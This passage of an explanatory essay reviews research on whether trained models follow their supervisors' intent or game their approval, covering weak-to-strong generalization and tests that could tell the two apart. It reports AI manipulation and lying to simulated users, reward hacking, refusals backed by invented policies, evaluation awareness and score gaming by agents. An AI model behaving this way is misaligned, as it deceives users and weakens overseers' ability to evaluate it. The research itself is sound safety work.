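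However, the question-answering half of the experiment has serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They used another language model to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and in 86 to 88 per cent of examples they did not. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

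They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, however, as it had in the original experiment, where that fall was the sign of reward hacking. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little about the stories, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on something else in the set-up.

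Chandna and his colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their critique also has limits. In the programming half, about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws accounted for most of the effect there. It also includes a reply from the original researchers, who point out that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

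The story questions are therefore a poor test of the two rules. A model that follows intent uses everything it knows, but this model usually didn't know the answer. In the earlier formula, its accuracy was stuck near 50 per cent, so it could only score better by sounding more convincing. That is still a danger, because companies do ask models questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer. But it is different from a model that knows the right fix and submits the one the engineer will like. The programming result is closer to that case, and nobody has retested it yet.

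### Finding the users who can be swayed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied that kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that other language models, playing users, had rated with a thumbs up or down.

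In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and gave a thumbs up when it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

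Most people would probably not reward such advice, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy scenario in which only a minority did. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the model also targeted them when the descriptions left out these traits.

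In this experiment, predicting the supervisor meant identifying which supervisor was present. Winning over 2 per cent of users can raise the average approval rate by at most two percentage points, so a company watching that average would hardly notice. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge it and can use only the weaknesses that raters share. A more capable model might need fewer clues to tell people apart, but the experiment didn't test that. The researchers found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, which shows that it wasn't limited to one small model but not that it grows with ability.

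Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data made little difference, even at 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove conversations that looked harmful. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking more often, which is harder to detect. The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their scenarios unrealistic. The results show what this sort of training can produce when some users reward bad advice, but the study didn't measure how many real users do so.

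Researchers often cite *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with people whether or not they are right, as an early sign of the same problem. A sycophantic model matches its answer to the view the user has expressed, and a model that predicts approval would do the same if users like agreement. But people also agree with one another in the text that models learn from, so the model might just be imitating polite conversation. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from later training on feedback. Better evidence would be a model that answers correctly when the user expresses no view but incorrectly when the user expresses a mistaken one. Even that would show only one habit, which might not extend to repairing software.

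A low score on a sycophancy test is not very reassuring either. The models that had learned to manipulate users often scored about the same as before on two such tests. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users showed no difference at all, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble the users it had learned to exploit.

### A small model that fools a large judge

A more recent experiment shows that a model can exploit its supervisor's errors without being more capable than the supervisor. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. They wanted it to score well with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that reasons before it gives a score. For the training itself, they taught smaller judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's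 scores and used those judges to supply the reward.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Models trained with these earned rising scores from the small judge, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. Other small judges had also learned to imitate the large judge's reasoning, and models trained with these earned very high scores from the large judge too. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the eight-billion-parameter model was refusing the request, inventing a usage policy it said the request violated, and adding an assessment that praised its own refusal. This model beat the comparison model about 90 per cent of the time in the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge.

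The model had never trained against either of the large judges. It found a weakness in a small imitation that the large judges shared. In this case, a more faithful imitation of the supervisor led to a trick that also worked on the supervisor.

Any person who asked for a story and got a refusal would see the problem, so this error is specific to automated graders. The result also complicates the link between ability and exploitation, because the small model didn't need to understand its judge. It could produce many outputs, and training strengthened whatever scored well, for up to 1,200 steps. Enough trial and error can partly replace understanding. A more capable model might find the same trick sooner, or find one that people would miss.

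### Reasoning about graders during training

Some models appear to reason about who is judging them, and at least one did so more as training went on. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. These versions came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after it submits a program.

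The researchers tested each version of the model for misbehaviour. The model mentioned that it might be in such a test in 2 per cent of samples early on and 20.6 per cent by the end, although its training had not included these tests. It never mentioned this during difficult engineering tasks, but its broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased there too.

Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. In one test, the model had to decide whether to falsify a log, and it mentioned oversight more often as training continued, even though its reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives also affected how often the model mentioned being evaluated. In another test, it learned that a high score on some questions would prevent its release, and it mentioned being evaluated more often as training continued. These mentions did not increase when the researchers reversed the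 rule so that a low score would prevent release.

None of this shows that o3 became better at predicting its graders. Metagaming includes mistaken guesses, and the model considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn a reward, some of which must have been wrong. In many of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about the same, and successful reward hacking during training remained very rare. Ability and the amount of reinforcement learning also increased together, so the study can't separate their effects. Højmark and colleagues expect both to matter. They argue that tracking the grader is a strategy that earns high scores in many settings, so more training makes a model more likely to discover it, and a model with greater situational awareness can discover it with less training. Their own experiments on o3 test whether its beliefs about the grader affect what it does.

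Later safety training had uneven effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of this training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In the test where high scores would prevent release, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the log test stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

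The second possibility is serious because models can represent their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its 2026 models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of that reward depended on representing the grader. The model might have used that representation to cheat, or only to work out what an unclear task required.

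### Errors the supervisor would take back

Greater ability could also favour intent-following. A capable model can also predict that the engineer would withdraw their approval of the random pause if someone showed them the customers who had paid twice. It can distinguish the engineer's blind spot about shared databases, which they would want to correct, from their dislike of slow programs, which they would stand by. A weaker model trained on the same labels may learn only which changes the engineer approves or rejects, and copy the mistakes along with the preferences.

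In the yes-or-no example, the model with foresight works out the right answer and then reverses it where it expects an error. It could therefore follow intent just by skipping the reversal. The training data also contain clues that the reversal is unintended, since a model that knows how people produce labels can recognize some labels as mistakes that nobody meant to teach.

This is a good reason to expect capable models to understand what their principals mean. Whether they act on that understanding depends partly on how much doing so reduces their agreement with the training labels. With perfect labels, it doesn't reduce agreement at all. With the supervisor who is wrong on 20 per cent of items, a fully capable model that leaves out the last step matches 80 per cent of the labels instead of 100. Training would then favour putting the step back, however well the model understood that the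 supervisor would regret the wrong labels.

Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of understanding in the therapy chatbot by letting it reason before it replied. Its reasoning almost never led it to withhold the harmful advice. It usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good, even in cases written to make that excuse as implausible as possible. However, the chatbot was a small model from 2024, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. A more capable model might recognize that the justification is an excuse, or it might produce a more convincing one.

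Ngo and colleagues imagine a model with one part that predicts the consequences of its actions and another that rates them. If the rating part is biased, improving the predictions makes the model better at pursuing the wrong goal. The first part may predict that the engineer would regret an approval, but that regret affects the model's choice only if the rating part gives it weight.

Developers could try to reward the model for openly using what it knows about the supervisor's errors. If it warned the supervisor before each likely mistake, and the warnings prevented half of the mistakes, the supervisor's error rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. An intent-following model with 95 per cent accuracy would then match 86 per cent of the labels instead of 77, and the most that any intent-following model could match would rise to 90 per cent. But a model that already scores well by predicting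 the errors would gain nothing from preventing them, so developers would have to reward the warnings directly.

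## Do strong models copy the errors of weak supervisors?

A capable model trained on flawed labels might learn the task without the flaws, or it might learn both. Researchers can measure which happens on tasks where they know the right answers and the supervisor often gets them wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models in place of human supervisors and trained much larger models on their labels. The larger models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization, but they also learned some of the supervisors' errors.

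### How much of the gap a student recovers

The experiment starts with a dataset that has correct labels. The researchers fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of it. The supervisor labels the other half, mistakes included, and the researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the *student*, on those labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task. The student's score is the *performance gap recovered*:

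performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of test items right, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student gets 75 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points and scores 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly also gets 60 per cent right and scores 0.

Scores in between are hard to interpret. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the supervisor gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Two very different students could both get 750 right:

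| Student | Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | Supervisor's errors repeated | Agreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies more | 600 of 600 | 150 of 400 | 250 | 85% |
| Copies less | 500 of 600 | 250 of 400 | 150 | 65% |

Both score 0.5, but one repeats nearly two thirds of the supervisor's errors and the other just over a third. The items that the supervisor got wrong are therefore more informative than the overall score. Let e be the share of items the supervisor gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the student repeats, and r the share of the remaining items that the student gets right. Then

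accuracy = (1 − e)r + e(1 − c)

agreement = (1 − e)r + ec

On a task with two possible answers, if e is the supervisor's error rate and c is the share of those errors that the student repeats, the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor minus its rate of agreement with the truth is e(2c − 1). The student therefore agrees with the supervisor more often than with the truth exactly when it repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors.

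A student may repeat its supervisor's error without having copied it, because some items are hard for everybody. The ceiling model in this example gets 100 items wrong without being trained on the supervisor's labels. If 80 of those are among the supervisor's 400 errors, a student that repeats 80 of the supervisor's errors may have learned none of them from the supervisor.

### Results from 2023

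Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. They also used the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which of two replies a human labeller preferred.

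| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Recovers less |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

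A positive score doesn't always mean that the training was useful. In chess, some student models with very weak supervisors beat the supervisor but did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning, so the model had lost some of its existing ability by training on the weak labels.

The reward-modelling results also need care because the "correct" answer is whichever reply a person preferred. A student that recovered the whole gap would therefore predict human approval very well. The task can show whether a student corrects a small model's errors in predicting people's preferences, but not whether it corrects mistakes people made when choosing between replies.

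In 2023, the researchers took the results as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to models more capable than people. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the introduction to the 2024 conference version.

### Copying and overfitting

Students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that repeated no errors could agree only on items the supervisor got right, so these students must have repeated some errors. This happened on all three kinds of task and with models of every size.

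But the larger the student, the less it agreed with its supervisor, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. This may be surprising, since larger students have more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels and were trained to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. They cite earlier studies in which one network had difficulty matching another's predictions despite having enough capacity.

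Two explanations fit this trend. A larger student may understand the real task better, so the small model's errors mislead it less. If so, a better student should resist other kinds of error too. Alternatively, the small model's errors may look nearly random to the larger student, in which case it would copy more of them once they became predictable.

Students also copied more of their supervisors' errors as training went on. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student hadn't seen any example twice, so it must have been learning general patterns in the labels, including patterns in the errors, and not just memorizing individual labels.

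Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. On the language tasks, stopping based on how well the student matched the supervisor's labels gained about a third as much.

### The confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement:

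loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, the loss measured in bits in the earlier example of the engineer's labels. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. For the largest students, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so they first learn from the supervisor what the task is.

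Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed repair a 70 per cent chance of working, while the student gives it 10 per cent and so has the verdict "no". The two terms together are equivalent to a single target of

0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175

Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student from 10 per cent towards 70, but the confidence loss pulls it only towards 17.5. The confidence loss therefore penalises the student much less for disagreeing with its supervisor.

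This method raised the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mostly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few of the best cases, the student agreed with the supervisor less often than it was correct, which for yes-or-no items means it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. But small students did slightly worse than before, and the method depended partly on knowing in advance that about half the items were correct.

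The extra term makes the student more confident in its existing predictions. That helps if those predictions are about the task. If the student had instead learned to predict what its supervisor would say, the term would strengthen those predictions.

### Making the errors easier to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of errors the supervisor made. In one test, they recorded the numbers that a mid-sized model computes internally for a set of science questions, and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisor classifier could use only some of these numbers. The student classifier could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers perfectly by ignoring the numbers the supervisor lacked. The students were only slightly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

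When the researchers instead flipped some correct labels at random, keeping the same error rate, the student did much better than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

Real language tasks gave similar results. Students learned the errors much sooner when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions than when they came from a small model. With random errors, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

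The most extreme test added the supervisor's label to each question and asked what the student thought. The student could then match every label by repeating one word from the prompt, and its knowledge of the task did almost nothing to prevent this. Average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

The result counts against the idea that better students simply resist errors. The tasks and the wrong labels were the same, and the main difference was how easily the student could predict those labels. This result doesn't show that large models will learn to simulate people, because repeating a word requires no understanding of whoever wrote it.

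### Replications and higher scores

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance. This agrees with the 2023 results, where the confidence loss had little effect at roughly these model sizes. EleutherAI also tried retraining the student on its own answers and removing suspicious labels, but neither helped consistently.

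The group offers a Bayesian explanation that matches the odds formula used earlier for the two rules. The labels fit the supervisor's habits better than they fit the truth, but because of pretraining the student starts out giving the truth a higher probability, so it copies the habits only after training on enough labels.

By the earlier calculation, if a supervisor gets 40 per cent of 10,000 yes-or-no labels wrong, a student that can't predict the errors needs about 9,710 bits to encode them. Students missed much of what they could have saved by predicting the errors, presumably because a small network's error patterns take a great many bits to describe using what a larger network has already learned.

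Another account starts from what each model knows before the student is trained. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60 per cent accuracy could reach 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor with 70 per cent. It studies complementary knowledge as an explanation, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. If each model knows things the other doesn't, the student can learn from the supervisor's labels without losing what it already knew.

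Later work has recovered more of the gap, at least with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with four billion at choosing between chat replies. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97 of it.

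One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each item and corrects its labels by combining them with the large model's own judgment. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough to correct the labels with them.

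The agents also found ways to raise their scores without learning anything from the supervisor. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On coding problems, agents ran the programs. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. The best method carried over to new maths and coding data, so these tricks don't explain all of the progress. But they are another reason not to infer a student's rule from its score.

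### When failing to fit the labels helps

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a connection between a student's improvement and its failure to copy. In their setting, answers are numbers and error means the average squared difference. The *misfit* is the error that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's after training. Under certain conditions,

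student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose two faults each have a true severity of 4, and a supervisor rates them 7 and 3. The student can only give both faults the same rating, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's ratings is 5 for each. The supervisor's mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the student's is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student's ratings and the supervisor's, is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error therefore equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

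The supervisor mistakenly rated one fault as worse than the other, and its ratings were too high by 1 on average. The student couldn't represent a difference between the faults, so it didn't learn that mistake, but it could represent ratings that were too high and learned to give them. If it had been able to rate the faults separately, it would have copied the supervisor's ratings of 7 and 3 and been no more accurate than the supervisor.

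The proof treats rules and labels as points in space. Training finds the point closest to the supervisor's labels in the set of rules the student can represent. If that set contains the true rule and the average of any two rules in it, then the lines from the student's point to the true rule and to the supervisor's labels meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. The condition about averages holds when training changes only a network's last layer, but fine-tuning usually changes the whole network. The theorem also requires that the student can represent the true rule, or something close to it. Otherwise, a student could disagree with its supervisor and be wrong in a different way.

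Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification tasks like those in the original experiment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derived a version that doesn't need the condition about averages. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that the best supervisor depends on the student. A less accurate supervisor may be better if the student can't represent that supervisor's errors.

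This theory offers little reassurance about more capable students, because a more flexible student can represent more of its supervisor's errors. Other explanations depend less on the student's limitations. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for harder parts that the supervisor never learned. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a good supervisor couldn't make up for pretraining that was poorly suited to the task.

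However, a student's prior knowledge of the task doesn't protect it from its supervisor's errors indefinitely. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image-processing networks and finds that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that, in classification generally, optimizing too hard makes the student rely too much on its supervisor.

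### Supervisors with systematic blind spots

Most of these studies assume the data has no particular bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers a supervisor that has learned a misleading association. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs may rely partly on the background. A small share of photographs, such as those of cows on sand, don't fit this association.

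In their theoretical model, a student given enough labels always improves on its supervisor if such exceptions are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the photographs it labels for the student. If the two shares of exceptions differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Experiments on real images supported this. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped consistently across ten pairs of models.

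The software company could easily have this problem. If the engineer learned to review code on projects where programs rarely shared a database, and now labels changes for a product where they often do, extra labels might not help the student much.

A strong model may also become confident in its supervisor's mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines four training methods, including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, for cases where the strong model is confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots. Variation in the strong model's own scores was the most useful warning sign. The similarity between its errors and the supervisor's was less informative and didn't explain the failures by itself. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models trained by weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct labels,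 and that confidently wrong labels do especially serious damage when the new data differ from the old.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which describes a method for fine-tuning a model without outside labels, also provides some evidence about human labels. On a dataset of preferences between assistant replies, the resulting model did substantially better than one trained on labels from real people. This suggests that the pretrained model could already recognize helpful replies well, and that training on the human labels made it worse at this. The result doesn't show whether the model trained on human labels learned the labellers' particular mistakes or was only affected by noise.

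Removing the supervisor also has risks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some feature other than truth was more salient to the model. No technique they tried was reliable on these datasets. What a typical person would say could be one such feature.

### From small models to people

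The 2023 trend, in which larger students copied fewer errors, is the best evidence here that more capable models tend to learn the intended task. How far it applies to human supervisors depends on why the students copied less. Pretraining text contains a vast amount about human mistakes, in textbooks that warn of common errors, in code reviews and in arguments, but almost nothing about the particular mistakes a small language model makes on a science quiz. A pretrained model may therefore need very few extra bits to predict a human supervisor's errors, and larger models probably need fewer still, so the trend could reverse, with larger students copying more errors.

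Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say it may make their results look too good. Their second concern is that pretraining probably included many of the test tasks in some form, with good human answers. A student might find it much harder to recover knowledge that no person had written down. They tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. When an older image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy supervised two of these models, they reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent, recovering 58 and 42 per cent of the gap respectively. So weak labels can draw out knowledge that the student never saw expressed as answers, at least for recognizing objects.

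The student in these experiments also didn't need to know that it had a supervisor. It received a question and a label, usually with nothing to indicate that a smaller model had produced the label or what kinds of errors to expect. Copying fewer errors under those conditions doesn't show that a student would still give the right answer if it could predict the supervisor's. An assistant trained by people can have a lot of information about who is judging it, and some models already reason about their graders during training.

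The form of training matters too. The original students learned from a fixed set of labels, and those trained on language tasks went through it only twice. The students couldn't search for outputs that the supervisor would wrongly accept, whereas a model in reinforcement learning can.

None of this shows that large models will copy people more than they copied small models. Human errors may be easier to predict, but for the same reason they may also be easier to recognize as errors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results hold when third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models. Those models would have been trained on a lot of text about the mistakes eight-year-olds make and why they are mistakes, and their answers would show whether they used that knowledge to reproduce the mistakes or to avoid them.

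## Which observations on uncheckable tasks would tell the two rules apart?

Schoolchildren would make useful supervisors for an experiment because researchers know the right answers and can also predict many of the children's mistakes. With both kinds of knowledge, they can look for situations in which intent-following and approval-predicting lead to different outputs. There are at least five, though in each of them something else could produce the same result:

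| Situation | Intent-following | Approval-predicting | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor holds a known false belief | Gives the true answer | Gives the answer that fits the belief | Wrong answer: the model shares the belief. Right answer: it doesn't know the supervisor holds it |
| Only the model can see a flaw | Repairs or reports the flaw | Leaves it out, unless a report would please the supervisor | Silence: the model missed the flaw or thought it trivial |
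| The truth will come out later, before the supervisor gives a score | Same output as if the truth stayed hidden | Switches to an output that will survive the discovery | Change: the warning made the model work harder. No change: it can't find anything better |
| A different person judges the work, but the instruction stays the same | Same substance, perhaps in other words | Changes the substance to suit the new judge | Change: the model thinks the new reader needs something else. No change: it can't predict either judge |
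| Someone asks about a flaw the model left out | Admits it | Denies it if the supervisor would believe the denial | Denial: the model never noticed the flaw. Admission: it agrees with any accusation |

The third row depends on when the engineer scores the work. Suppose the engineer plans to run the payment program under heavy traffic on Tuesday, which would expose the random pause. Predicting approval favors the proper fix if the engineer scores the work on Wednesday, but not if the engineer scores it on Monday. A model that follows intent would submit the proper fix in both cases.

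### Ruling out inability

A wrong fix may only mean that the model didn't know the right one. A model can also produce a right fix by trying to predict what the engineer would approve and getting the prediction wrong.

Suppose researchers collect 100 faults for which the engineer would approve a wrong fix and reject the right one, and the model submits the wrong fix for 40 of them. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on right answers to similar faults, and the copy repairs 70 of the 100. If the original model is able to repair the same 70, lack of ability explains at most 30 of its 40 wrong fixes, and it could have repaired at least ten of those faults.

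The 60 right fixes need a similar check. If the model, when asked, correctly predicts the engineer's verdict on 50 of the 100 faults, then it could have foreseen the rejection of at least ten of its right fixes. This model would provide some evidence for each rule, on different faults, as we would expect if it had learned a patchwork of habits.

A cleaner test keeps the fault the same and changes only the supervisor. If the model submits the proper fix to an engineer who understands shared databases and the random pause to one who doesn't, it can clearly make the proper fix. Researchers would still have to check that the two engineers want the same thing.

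### Knowing the answer when the supervisor doesn't

To mark any of these tests, researchers need to know the right answers, and the training supervisor must not know them. If the supervisor knew them, the tasks would be checkable and the two rules would give the same outputs.

Friedl and colleagues describe two ways a model can know more than the people questioning it. It may have information they lack, or it may infer more from the same information. Their example of the second is a drone that measures distances with a laser. Its operators receive the same measurements but can't tell an object's shape from the raw numbers. An experimenter can imitate the first case by hiding evidence from the supervisor, and the second by choosing a less skilled supervisor.

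Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) relate their work in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* to a version of this called *sandwiching*, in which the model is more capable than the people who supervise it but less capable than the experts who mark the results.

Both arrangements have the same weakness. If experts know the answer, they have probably written about the subject, and the model may have been trained on what they wrote. A model that predicts what an expert would say will then pass the test, even though it might fail on a question that no expert can answer.

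### Christiano's translation test

Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Developers train the model to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of French words, but not about tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so if it answers badly, it probably hasn't learned to report the information it has.

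Tone might be harder to describe than grammar, so Christiano preferred to compare two models on the same questions about tone, one trained with questions of that kind and one without. He also suggested dividing the questions in other ways, such as training a model on sentences at or below an eighth-grade reading level and testing it on college-level ones.

He wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalize better from a thousand, because the real problem has only a few large steps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On a third kind, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on a fourth they never get the right answer. A model has to generalize from the first three kinds to the fourth.

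Christiano guessed that the simple version of the experiment would fail. He thought it would be much more likely to succeed if training also rewarded plausible answers in the untested category. For example, someone who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can still see that a dictionary definition doesn't answer a question about the writer's mood. After that training, the model should give either truthful answers about tone or convincing made-up ones. Truthful answers might be easier to learn because the model already gives them for grammar and word meanings.

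But the extra reward comes from a person who can't check the answer, so a model that predicts approval would score well, and a true answer that sounded unlikely would lose reward. The experiment would therefore measure whether honesty learned in the other categories persists under some pressure towards approval. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

He didn't expect models of that time, such as GPT-3, to follow the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have had a more ordinary cause. He worried mainly that a success might also mislead, because the internet has many honest explanations of French and little convincing nonsense about it. That makes honesty easier to learn for French than for something nobody has written about. He suggested repeating the test with a model that plays the computer game StarCraft and explains what is happening, but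 has never read anything about the game.

### From programming to history, and from easy puzzles to hard ones

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran many similar experiments on models that are now old. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested it on a different kind of instruction. They did this for 69 pairs of training and test sets.

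To allow for inability, they compared each result with the best accuracy they could get by training on the test set's own kind of question:

elicitation = accuracy after training on the first kind / best accuracy after training on the second kind

A model trained only on Python programming chose correctly on 84 per cent of questions about American history, where random choice would get 50. Its elicitation, meaning its accuracy divided by the best accuracy reached by training on the history questions themselves, was 87 per cent, which implies a best accuracy of about 97 per cent. That ceiling is an imperfect measure of what the model already knew, because training on the history questions can also teach it something new.

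Training on easy tasks also helped with hard ones. Clymer and colleagues defined difficulty by how many English speakers could judge an answer. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, the model reached 75 per cent elicitation on much harder ones. That counts against the rule "predict someone who can do only the easy puzzles", but not against "predict someone who is good at puzzles". They accept that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgements.

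The results were much worse on other test sets, which were designed to detect particular mistakes. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model often preferred a response that broke a clear instruction if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for breaking it. It also favoured responses that repeated common misconceptions. Larger models generalized better from one subject to another, but on average they did no better on these sets. The researchers then tried seven training methods on a benchmark of 15 pairs, and the best method was close to chance, or worse, on six of the pairs.

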